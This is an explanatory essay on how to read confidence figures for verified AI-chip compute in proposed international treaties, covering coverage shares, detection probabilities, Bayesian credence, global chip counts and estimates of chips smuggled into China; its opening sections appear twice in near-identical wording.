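# Confidence claims about verified compute in AI treaty design

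## What a claim about verified compute says

Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence often set rules for compute, meaning the computing work, or the hardware able to do it, that goes into training and running AI models. Most of that hardware consists of AI chips, specialised processors housed by the thousand in data centers. An agreement might cap the size of training runs, or require certain safety tests before a model is widely used. Each party would want to know whether the others were following the rules, so people who design such agreements offer figures, such as the percentage of the world's AI chips that would be under verification or the probability that the checks would catch a violation. No treaty with such rules is in force, so these figures describe proposed regimes, and the same figure can mean quite different things.

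### Why proposals regulate chips

Checking the finished model directly would be simpler than verifying compute, if it worked. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of AI models are too weak to verify those workings reliably to another party. The brief focuses on compute instead, for five reasons. First, the most capable models need enormous amounts of it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters of chips are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Third, an authority can withhold chips because they are physical, whereas anyone can copy a file. Fourth, compute can be measured. Fifth, few companies control the supply, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

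Of these reasons, measurability is what makes a percentage possible. Concentration helps too, since chips could be counted from a manufacturer's output without relying on the word of the inspected state. But a regime built on hardware can be evaded. The board mentions smuggling, tampering before installation, and renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes the worst on two further points: developers may learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms may draw far more capability from the same number of chips. If so, small data centers need checking as well as large ones, and the amount of cheating that matters shrinks each year.

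Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. They call the party being assessed the prover and the party assessing it the verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each state would usually be both. A verifier can use satellite images and espionage without the prover's help, but these reveal little about which computations run inside a building, so Harack and colleagues see more potential in cooperative methods. Cooperation starts with a declaration, in which the prover reports the identity and location of its chips to the verifier.

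*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into checking declared compute and ruling out undeclared compute. For declared compute, the verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the prover claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared compute, it has to confirm that the known data centers are not doing unreported work, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper describes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Many of the technical devices do not exist yet or have not been tested under attack.

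Undeclared compute is harder to verify than declared compute. Harack and colleagues find that a prover has ample means to show which hardware a particular building contains, such as inspectors, monitored entrances and tamper-evident equipment. But the prover cannot show that no other building matters, however open it is at the declared site. A very high confidence figure for declared chips can therefore be sound even if there are undeclared chips elsewhere, which is the larger worry.

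### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China held a first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and lists verification and the lack of strategic trust among the obstacles to going further. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in September that a first session had taken place within trade talks in the United States. A summit in Washington that month added a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled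 another round of the dialogue for November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

These agreements don't limit compute or require anyone to declare chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in November as an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The presidents met again in Shenzhen that month and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China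 Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had moved earlier that week to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and that Trump spoke in Shenzhen against global regulation of AI.

The United Nations' aims are broader but less detailed. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council a day later that cooperation would mean common methods to evaluate and verify risks. It remains open whether these methods would involve counting chips.

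### The parts of a claim

A treaty proposal might include a claim like "98.5% of chips are verified with 90% confidence." How reassuring this is depends on details it leaves out, starting with what "verified" means. The Scientific Advisory Board's list of things one could verify ranges from the number and location of chips in use to the data in a training run and the industry in which a system operates. "Verified" could mean that an inspector has read a chip's serial number once, or that an inspector can reconstruct every computation the chip performed last year, which is much rarer. The percentage means little until whoever makes the claim says which check a chip has to pass.

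A coverage share is the fraction of all relevant compute that is under verification, so it depends on how compute is measured and which chips the total includes. Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 chips and a verifier has checked 985,000 of them. By count, coverage is 98.5%. Now suppose that 900,000 of the declared chips are older models, each as powerful as one Nvidia H100, and 100,000 are newer models, each as powerful as four. The declared total is then 1,300,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses computing power as a number of H100s. If the 15,000 unchecked chips are all newer models, they amount to 60,000 H100-equivalents, and coverage is 95.4%. If the state also owns 200,000 undeclared chips, coverage by count is 985,000 out of 1,200,000, or about 82%. The verifier has done the same work in all three cases, but it cannot simply look up a total that includes undeclared chips.

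**The size of the violation.** A regime needs to state what counts as a significant violation, meaning the smallest amount of cheating it is designed to catch. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. That is an absolute quantity, so comparing it with a coverage percentage requires converting the percentage into a number of chips. If the world held 10 million H100-equivalents (a round number for illustration), the 1.5% outside verification would be 150,000, enough for many violations of that size at once. Leaving fewer than 5,000 unverified would require coverage above 99.95%. Often, most of the unverified chips will be broken, obsolete or scattered among small owners, but that is less reassuring if training across many sites works as well as Harack and colleagues assume.

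Checks can miss violations, so a claim needs a **detection probability**, the chance that the checks raise an alarm if a violation of the stated size occurs. It should also give the **false alarm rate**, the chance that they raise an alarm when there is no violation. An alarm can be a refused inspection as well as the discovery of a secret data center. Baker and colleagues note that a violator may refuse to cooperate with an inspection, and that a treaty could define the refusal as a procedural violation and presume that it hides something worse.

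The strength of a detection claim depends on the time allowed, so a 90% chance of detection per year is much weaker than 90% per month. If the chance of detection is constant over time, 90% within a year corresponds to about 17% in any one month and about 44% within three months. A violator who needs three months of computing would therefore probably finish undetected. The verifier might still detect the violation by the end of the year, but by then the trained model would exist, and copies of it are easy to hide.

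How well verification works depends on whether violations are deliberate. Random checks find clerical errors at a predictable rate because the errors are spread roughly evenly across a list of chips, but a state that means to cheat will do so where nobody checks. Baker and colleagues require verification to work against states determined to conceal non-compliance. This is a demanding standard, partly because the value of some of their verification layers depends on the violator. A whistleblower program, for example, is less useful when a violation needs few accomplices or the accomplices are loyal. A success rate against a company that neglected its paperwork may therefore be a very poor guide to success against a defence ministry that chose its staff carefully.

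### Four readings of one sentence

Even with all these details, the two percentages in the invented sentence can stand for different kinds of quantity, which allows at least four readings.

If the sentence reports a coverage share, it means that 98.5% of chips are under verification and 1.5% are not. This is a count, and it is unclear what "with 90% confidence" adds to it. The phrase might express doubt about the total or about the quality of the individual checks, but the writer would have to say which. The figure for tracked chips in the proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* is a coverage share. A coverage share by itself doesn't give the probability of catching a cheat among the covered chips, let alone among the rest.

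If the sentence gives a detection probability, it describes the design of the checks, which would raise an alarm with 90% probability if 1.5% or more of the chips were in violation. Yonadav Shavit's 90% target for chip inspections is also a detection probability. Such a number is conditional on a violation, so it doesn't depend on how trustworthy the state is, and it holds before any inspection takes place.

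A statistician would probably read the sentence as a confidence bound, which is a statement about results. The verifier has drawn chips at random from a list, found nothing wrong, and concludes with 90% confidence that at least 98.5% of the chips on the list comply. The 90% describes the method, which would give a correct bound at least 90% of the time if it were applied to many lists. It is not the probability that this particular bound is correct.

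The arithmetic behind the bound and the detection probability can be the same, which is one reason people confuse them. Suppose the list is very long and the inspection never misses a bad chip. If 1.5% of the chips are bad, the chance that a random sample of 153 contains none of them is 0.985 multiplied by itself 153 times, or just under 10%. So before the inspection, a sample of 153 has a 90% chance of detecting a violation of that size. After a clean inspection, the same sample supports the bound of 98.5% with 90% confidence. Both statements cover only the sampling frame, the list from which the verifier drew the chips, because a chip missing from that list could not be selected.

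Most readers outside statistics, including, I suspect, most ministers, would misread the claim as meaning that there is a 90% probability that at least 98.5% of chips are in order.

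## What a claim about verified compute says

Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence often set rules for compute, meaning the computing work, or the hardware able to do it, that goes into training and running AI models. Most of that hardware consists of AI chips, which are specialised processors housed in data centers. An agreement might cap the size of training runs, or require certain safety tests before a model goes into wide use. Each party would want to know whether the others were following the rules, so people who design such agreements offer figures for the percentage of the world's AI chips that would be under verification, or the probability that the checks would catch a violation. No treaty with such a clause is in force, so these figures describe regimes that have only been proposed. The same figure can also mean quite different things.

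### Why proposals regulate chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, finds that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of AI models are too weak to verify those workings reliably to another party. Direct checks on a finished model would be simpler if they worked, but the board turns to compute instead, for five reasons. First, the most capable models need enormous amounts of it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters of chips are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Third, chips are physical, so an authority can withhold them, unlike files, which anyone can copy. Fourth, compute is measurable. Fifth, few companies control the supply, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

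A percentage is possible only if compute can be measured. Concentrated chip production also helps, because a manufacturer's output could give a count of chips that doesn't depend on what the inspected state reports. But states could evade a hardware-based regime, and the board mentions smuggling, tampering before installation, and renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume the worst on two further points. Developers may learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms may get far more capability from the same number of chips. If so, inspectors need to check small data centers as well as large ones, and the amount of cheating needed to matter shrinks each year.

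Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. They call the party being assessed the prover and the party assessing it the verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each state would usually be both. Satellite images and espionage don't require the prover's cooperation, but they reveal little about which computations run inside a building, so Harack and colleagues see more potential in cooperative methods. Cooperation starts with a declaration, in which the prover tells the verifier the identity and location of its chips.

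*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work between declared and undeclared compute. For declared compute, the verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the prover claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared compute, it has to confirm that known data centers are not doing unreported work, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper describes six layers of verification for these tasks: security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. When the paper was written, engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technical devices.

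Undeclared compute is harder to verify than declared compute. Harack and colleagues find that a prover has ample means to show which hardware a particular building contains, such as inspectors, monitored entrances and tamper-evident equipment. But no amount of openness at the declared site can establish the negative claim that no other building matters. A very high confidence figure for declared chips can therefore be sound without resolving the larger worry about undeclared ones.

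### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and lists verification and the lack of strategic trust among the obstacles to going further. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a first session had taken place as part of trade talks in the United States. At a summit in Washington that month, the two sides added a communication channel for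 AI incidents and scheduled another round for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

These agreements don't limit compute or require anyone to declare chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in November as an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve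 humans, Bessent says* (2026). AsiaOne also reported that the US Commerce Department moved in the same week to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The United Nations' proposals are broader but less detailed. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would mean common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). It is an open question whether these methods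 would involve counting chips.

### The parts of a claim

A treaty proposal might contain a claim like this invented one: "98.5% of chips are verified with 90% confidence." How reassuring the claim is depends on details it omits, starting with what "verified" means. The Scientific Advisory Board's list of things one could verify ranges from the number of chips in use and their location to the data in a training run and the industry in which a system operates. An inspector who has read a chip's serial number once has verified something, and so has an inspector who can reconstruct every computation the chip performed last year, which is far harder. The percentage means little unless the claim specifies which checks a chip has to pass.

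A coverage share is the fraction of all relevant compute that is under verification, so it depends on how the total is measured and what it includes. Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 chips and a verifier has checked 985,000 of them. By count, coverage is 98.5%. Suppose also that 900,000 of the declared chips are older models, each as powerful as one Nvidia H100, and 100,000 are newer models, each as powerful as four. In H100-equivalents, a unit that converts chips of different kinds into the number of H100s with the same computing power, the state has declared 1,300,000. If the 15,000 unchecked chips are all new, they amount to 60,000 H100-equivalents, and coverage is 95.4%. If the state also owns 200,000 undeclared chips, coverage by count is 985,000 out of 1,200,000, or about 82%. The verifier has checked the same chips in every case, and it cannot simply look up how many chips the state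 left undeclared.

A percentage also has to be compared with the amount of cheating that would matter, so the designers of a regime need to name a significant violation, the smallest one they intend to catch. Baker and colleagues set the scope of their analysis at the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. That is an absolute quantity, so the percentage has to be converted into a number of chips before the two can be compared. If the world held 10 million H100-equivalents (a round number for illustration), the 1.5% outside verification would be 150,000, enough for many violations of that size at once. Coverage would have to exceed 99.95% to leave fewer than 5,000 unverified. Often the unverified chips will mostly be broken, obsolete or scattered among small owners, but scattering is less of an obstacle to cheating if training across many sites works as well as Harack and colleagues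 assume.

Checks can miss violations, so a claim needs a detection probability, the chance that the checks raise an alarm if a violation of the stated size takes place. It also needs a false alarm rate, the chance that they raise an alarm when there is no violation. An alarm can come from a refused inspection as well as from the discovery of a secret data center. Baker and colleagues note that a violator may refuse to cooperate, and that a treaty could define the refusal as a violation of procedure and presume that it hides something worse.

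A 90% chance of detecting a violation within a year is a much weaker claim than a 90% chance within a month. If the chance of detection is constant over time, 90% within a year corresponds to about 17% in any one month and about 44% within three months. A violator who needs three months of computing would finish undetected more often than not. The verifier might still detect the violation later in the year, but by then the model would be trained and copies of it would be easy to hide.

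Each of these numbers depends on an assumption about the adversary. Clerical errors can fall almost anywhere in a list of chips, so random checks find them at a predictable rate, but a state that means to cheat will do it where nobody checks. Baker and colleagues require verification to work against states determined to conceal non-compliance. Some of their own layers show why this standard is demanding. The value of a whistleblower program, for instance, depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A success rate against a company that neglected its paperwork is therefore a poor guide to the success rate against a defence ministry that chose its staff carefully.

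### Four readings of one sentence

Even with all these details in place, the two percentages in the invented sentence can stand for different kinds of quantity.

If the sentence describes a coverage share, it means that 98.5% of chips are under verification and 1.5% are not. The purpose of "with 90% confidence" is then unclear. It might express doubt about the total or about the quality of the individual checks, but the author would have to specify which. The figure for tracked chips in the proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* is a coverage share. A coverage share alone doesn't give the probability of catching a cheat among the covered chips, let alone among the rest.

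Read as a detection probability, the sentence means that the checks are designed to raise an alarm with at least 90% probability if 1.5% or more of the chips are in violation. Yonadav Shavit's 90% target for chip inspections is also a detection probability. Such a probability is conditional on a violation, applies before any inspection takes place, and involves no judgment about whether the prover is likely to cheat.

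A statistician would probably read the sentence as a confidence bound, which is a statement about results. The verifier has drawn chips at random from a list, found nothing wrong, and concludes with 90% confidence that at least 98.5% of the chips on the list comply. "Confidence" here describes the method, which would give a correct bound at least 90% of the time if it were applied to many lists. It is not the probability that this particular bound is correct.

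The arithmetic behind the bound and the detection probability can be the same, which is one reason people confuse them. This example assumes a very long list and an inspection that never misses a bad chip. If 1.5% of the chips are bad, the chance that a random sample of 153 contains none of them is 0.985^153, or just under 10%. Before the inspection, a sample of that size therefore gives a 90% chance of detecting a violation that large. After a clean inspection, the same sample supports the bound that at least 98.5% of the chips are good, with 90% confidence. Both statements cover only the sampling frame, the list from which the verifier drew the chips, because a chip missing from that list could not have been selected.

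Most readers outside statistics, and probably most ministers, would instead take the claim to mean that there is a 90% probability that at least 98.5% of chips are in order. That is a credence, meaning how probable the verifier thinks something is after seeing the evidence. It is usually what a government wants to know, and it is the only one of the four quantities that depends on what the verifier believed beforehand. If a verifier inspects 153 chips without finding a fault, and then learns from a reliable defector that a warehouse of chips is missing from the list, it can still state the same confidence bound for the list, but its credence that the prover is complying should fall sharply.

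### From detection probability to credence

Bayes' rule connects the two. Let *p* be the prior, the probability that the verifier gave to a significant violation before the checks. Let *d* be the detection probability and *f* the false alarm rate. If the checks run and no alarm sounds, the verifier's credence in a violation should be

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

The numerator is the probability that there is a violation and the checks miss it. The denominator adds the probability that there is no violation and no false alarm, which gives the total probability that the checks raise no alarm.

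With a 10% prior probability of cheating, a detection probability of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the prover would be cheating in 100 of 1,000 cases. The checks would catch 90 of these and miss 10. In the 900 cases where the prover complies, the checks would raise 45 false alarms and no alarm in the other 855. There would therefore be no alarm in 865 cases, of which 10, or about 1.2%, are violations. There would be an alarm in 135 cases, of which 90, or 67%, are violations.

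With the same checks and other priors, the results are as follows.

| Prior credence in a violation | After silence | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 89% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 30% | 99% |

When the checks find nothing, the odds of a violation are divided by 9.5, whatever the verifier believed beforehand. The table shows that if the checks catch 90% of violations and find none, the chance of a violation is roughly 10% only for a verifier who started at even odds. Two governments can accept every technical detail of a regime, see the same year pass without an alarm, and still end it with estimates of 1% and 30%, because one began mildly suspicious and the other nearly sure there was a violation.

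The false alarm rate has little effect on the credence in a violation after silence, but a large effect on the credence after an alarm. In the basic example, raising the rate from 5% to 20% raises the credence after silence only from 1.2% to 1.4%. The credence after an alarm falls from 67% to 33%, so a government that acted on every alarm would accuse an innocent state two times out of three. A detection probability quoted without a false alarm rate is therefore incomplete. For example, a siren that went off at random 90% of the time would have a 90% detection probability but would give no information about whether a violation had occurred.

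The detection probability in the formula also has to cover all the ways the prover might cheat, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the 10% prior is split evenly between misuse of declared chips, which the checks detect 90% of the time, and a hidden data center, which they detect 20% of the time. If the checks find nothing, the credence in cheating is about 5%, roughly four times the earlier answer, and nearly all of it concerns the hidden site. It would be easy to apply the 90% rate to both kinds of cheating by mistake, which would make the credence too low.

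No inspection supplies the prior, so a verifier has to estimate it from intelligence, the prover's record and incentives, and ultimately judgment. The prior also depends on the regime, since a prover who expects to get caught has less reason to cheat, and the Scientific Advisory Board counts deterrence among the functions of verification. Good checks therefore argue for a lower prior, although how much lower is a guess. That guess matters a good deal for design. If the false alarm rate is 5%, a verifier who starts with a 10% credence that the prover is cheating needs a detection probability of about 91% to bring that credence down to 1% after an inspection raises no alarm. One who starts at 50% needs about 99%. Whether 1% is low enough to sign a treaty on is a political matter.

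## Counting all the chips a percentage refers to

A verifier can count the chips it has checked, but it has to estimate how many exist. The usual method is a form of bookkeeping. It starts from what the factories produced, subtracts the chips that have gone to scrap or not yet left the maker's warehouse, and matches the rest to owners and then to buildings:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{produced} - \text{unsold} - \text{retired} - \text{verified}$$

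The number of chips unaccounted for is a small difference between large numbers, so a modest error in any of them can exceed that difference. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem when they account for uranium and plutonium.

### Why proposals follow the supply chain

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six would track chip production. Six would use satellites to look for data centers, so most proposals combine chip tracking with satellite searches. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to be more robust because it depends less on the size of the violation. Smaller data centers are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container. A chip recorded when it leaves the factory is just as traceable whether its destination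 holds a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, although a violator who needs fewer chips can more easily steal enough of them in transit.

Monitoring chip production also means watching far fewer places than monitoring data centers. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers large enough for 100 H100-equivalents, not counting any that are mistaken for something else.

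Under such a regime, inspectors would record each chip at fabrication and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored facility. The parties would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the regime. A draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, one of the eight proposals, would also halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. If this worked, the parties would need to search for hidden data centers only once, when the agreement started, because no new chips could reach them.

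Older chips are hard to count because nobody tracked them from the factory. Their share of total computing capacity would fall quickly if sales kept growing. Quarterly additions of capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If total capacity grew at that pace, chips from before the agreement would make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. A regime could therefore report rising coverage every year without finding any of the old chips. Capping chip production would remove most of this effect.

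### Estimating production

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects AI industry data. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its total as 20.2 million by the end of 2025. They call these "chips", but the unit appears to be H100-equivalents. Their figure of 1.12 million for China, for example, closely matches the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for official Nvidia sales there (400,000 H100-equivalents) and Huawei's output (710,000).

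Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter, but not the number of chips sold. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to divide the revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. The resulting count depends heavily on that price. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Epoch AI estimates revenue of about $126 billion, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

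Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and the equivalent of 3 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's total is only about 2% below Huang's because the two differences nearly cancel. Epoch AI treats 100,000 Blackwells at a Texas data center as about 250,000 H100-equivalents, and at that ratio the model's total computing power is about 7% below Huang's.

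The evidence is best for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's chips from the revenue of Google's supplier Broadcom and from modelled production costs and profit margins. When Epoch AI revised these assumptions in January 2026, its estimate of the chips' computing power rose by 36%, although its estimate of their number rose by only 5%. In March, it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because of a disclosure by Amazon. One H100 is equivalent to roughly 1.5 Trainium2 chips, so the cut removed about 730,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.6% of a total of 20.2 million.

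Most of the 90% intervals for individual chips and periods in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. The world total should be more precise because errors for different makers will partly cancel, but the revisions suggest that nobody outside the companies knows it to within 1 or 2%. A treaty could require the makers to open their shipment records to inspectors, which would remove most of the guesswork about prices.

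A second check, by Epoch AI, compared the packaging and memory that the estimated chips would have needed with what suppliers could provide. In 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity and about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value. The remaining supply limits how many chips the count could have missed. If the other 10% of the memory had gone into unrecorded chips of the same kind, those chips would have equaled a ninth of recorded output, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents that year.

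The real number is probably much smaller because, as Epoch AI points out, the remainder also includes other companies' chips, idle capacity and errors in the estimates. The remainder can still reveal large movements. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of memory outside the four companies' chips rose to about 38%, which fits reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling before new US export controls. The same check would be nearly useless for processor wafers. AI chips used only about 10% of the most advanced wafers in 2025, so a hidden production run could go unnoticed among the processors for phones.

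### Subtracting what is not in use

After it is sold, a chip may spend weeks or months with a company that assembles servers, or in a data center still waiting for power. Assuming a three-month delay between sale and operation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold were operating at the end of 2025. A treaty's total should include the other 4 million, because a chip in a crate is easier to divert than one in a running data center. The sales figures also leave out finished chips that the makers still hold, such as the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses.

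Retirements have the opposite effect, because Epoch AI does not subtract worn-out chips from its count. This matters little so far, since about half of the computing power in the count was sold in 2025 and chips probably last three to six years, but it will matter more as the stock ages. Even for CoreWeave, a cloud company that publishes its chip numbers, Epoch AI had to assume that about half of the 2022 fleet was gone by the end of 2023. A verifier can't accept such an assumption from the state it is inspecting, which could report chips as scrapped and move them to another building. The verifier would have to see the chips destroyed, or at least recover the parts with serial numbers.

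### From chips to owners and buildings

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave (about 850,000) and xAI (about 550,000) account for the rest of the 15.7 million.

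"Traced" is too strong a word for this. For the five large companies, Epoch AI mostly estimates what share of Nvidia's revenue each one provided. Nvidia says its largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half is divided among them. Epoch AI then adjusts the shares to fit the companies' reported capital spending, which raised Meta's 2025 share from 11% to about 13%. The method is sensible for studying an industry, but nobody has matched individual chips to owners, and the estimates would not reveal a few hundred thousand chips missing from a large company's fleet.

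Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, wherever the data center is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only about 3 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this search covered only large sites, so a wider one would find more. An older Epoch AI dataset on clusters covered a similar share, 10–20% of computing power in early 2025, but only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Public evidence on location is thus especially weak for China, one of the countries any treaty would most need to cover.

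Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and about 3.36 million are elsewhere. Smaller cloud companies probably own much of the second group. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That estimate rests on their judgment of how much more tracing would achieve, and errors in the 20.2 million figure carry over to it.

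Newer estimates of where chips end up are based on customs records. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that since 2022, 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The method relies on almost all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report. By number of chips, China's share is about 18%, so the average chip there is only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

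### Chips smuggled into China

US export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have had strong reasons to evade them, so the controls offer a test of supply-chain tracking under pressure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

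The researchers built the interval from two separate estimates. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted from legal supply chains or disappeared. Most of these come from two cases, one involving servers from the US manufacturer Supermicro (about 141,000) and the other a gap between the purchases and visible stock of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (about 111,000). Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or overstated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up for undetected cases. This gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

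Much of the result depends on the detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, with a 90% interval that the main text gives as 10–80% and a footnote as 10–60%. This choice relies on studies of other crimes, where authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. A median of 530,000 H100-equivalents at a 25% detection rate implies that roughly 130,000 remain after the discounts. With the same evidence, a 10% detection rate would give 1.3 million and an 80% rate about 165,000. Researchers have no sample of known smugglers from which to measure the rate, so most of the interval's width comes from a judgment by analogy.

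The other estimate starts from the market inside China. Journalists counted dozens of vendors offering restricted chips, and Epoch AI multiplies an estimated number of vendors (38 to 150 for 2024) by yearly sales per vendor (204 to 12,000 chips). It allows for larger sales during a 2025 ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and adds chips that buyers imported without a broker. The median is about 700,000, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

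Epoch AI then simulated both estimates many times and averaged the draws, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging narrows the interval because high draws from one estimate are often paired with low draws from the other. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit of either estimate. The narrowing would be justified if the two estimates' errors were independent, but the estimates share some cases and rely partly on the same kind of reporting, so the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow. The 90% is a degree of belief based on the inputs the researchers chose, not a result from a random sample.

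Later evidence does not point to a smaller number. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds this mismatch consistent with smuggling. In December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If these were all H100s, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1 million chips at 1,472 watts each, Epoch AI's figure for a chip and its share of the server equipment, or 2.1 million at the chip's own rating of 700 watts. Some may have arrived after 2025, when Epoch AI's estimate ends.

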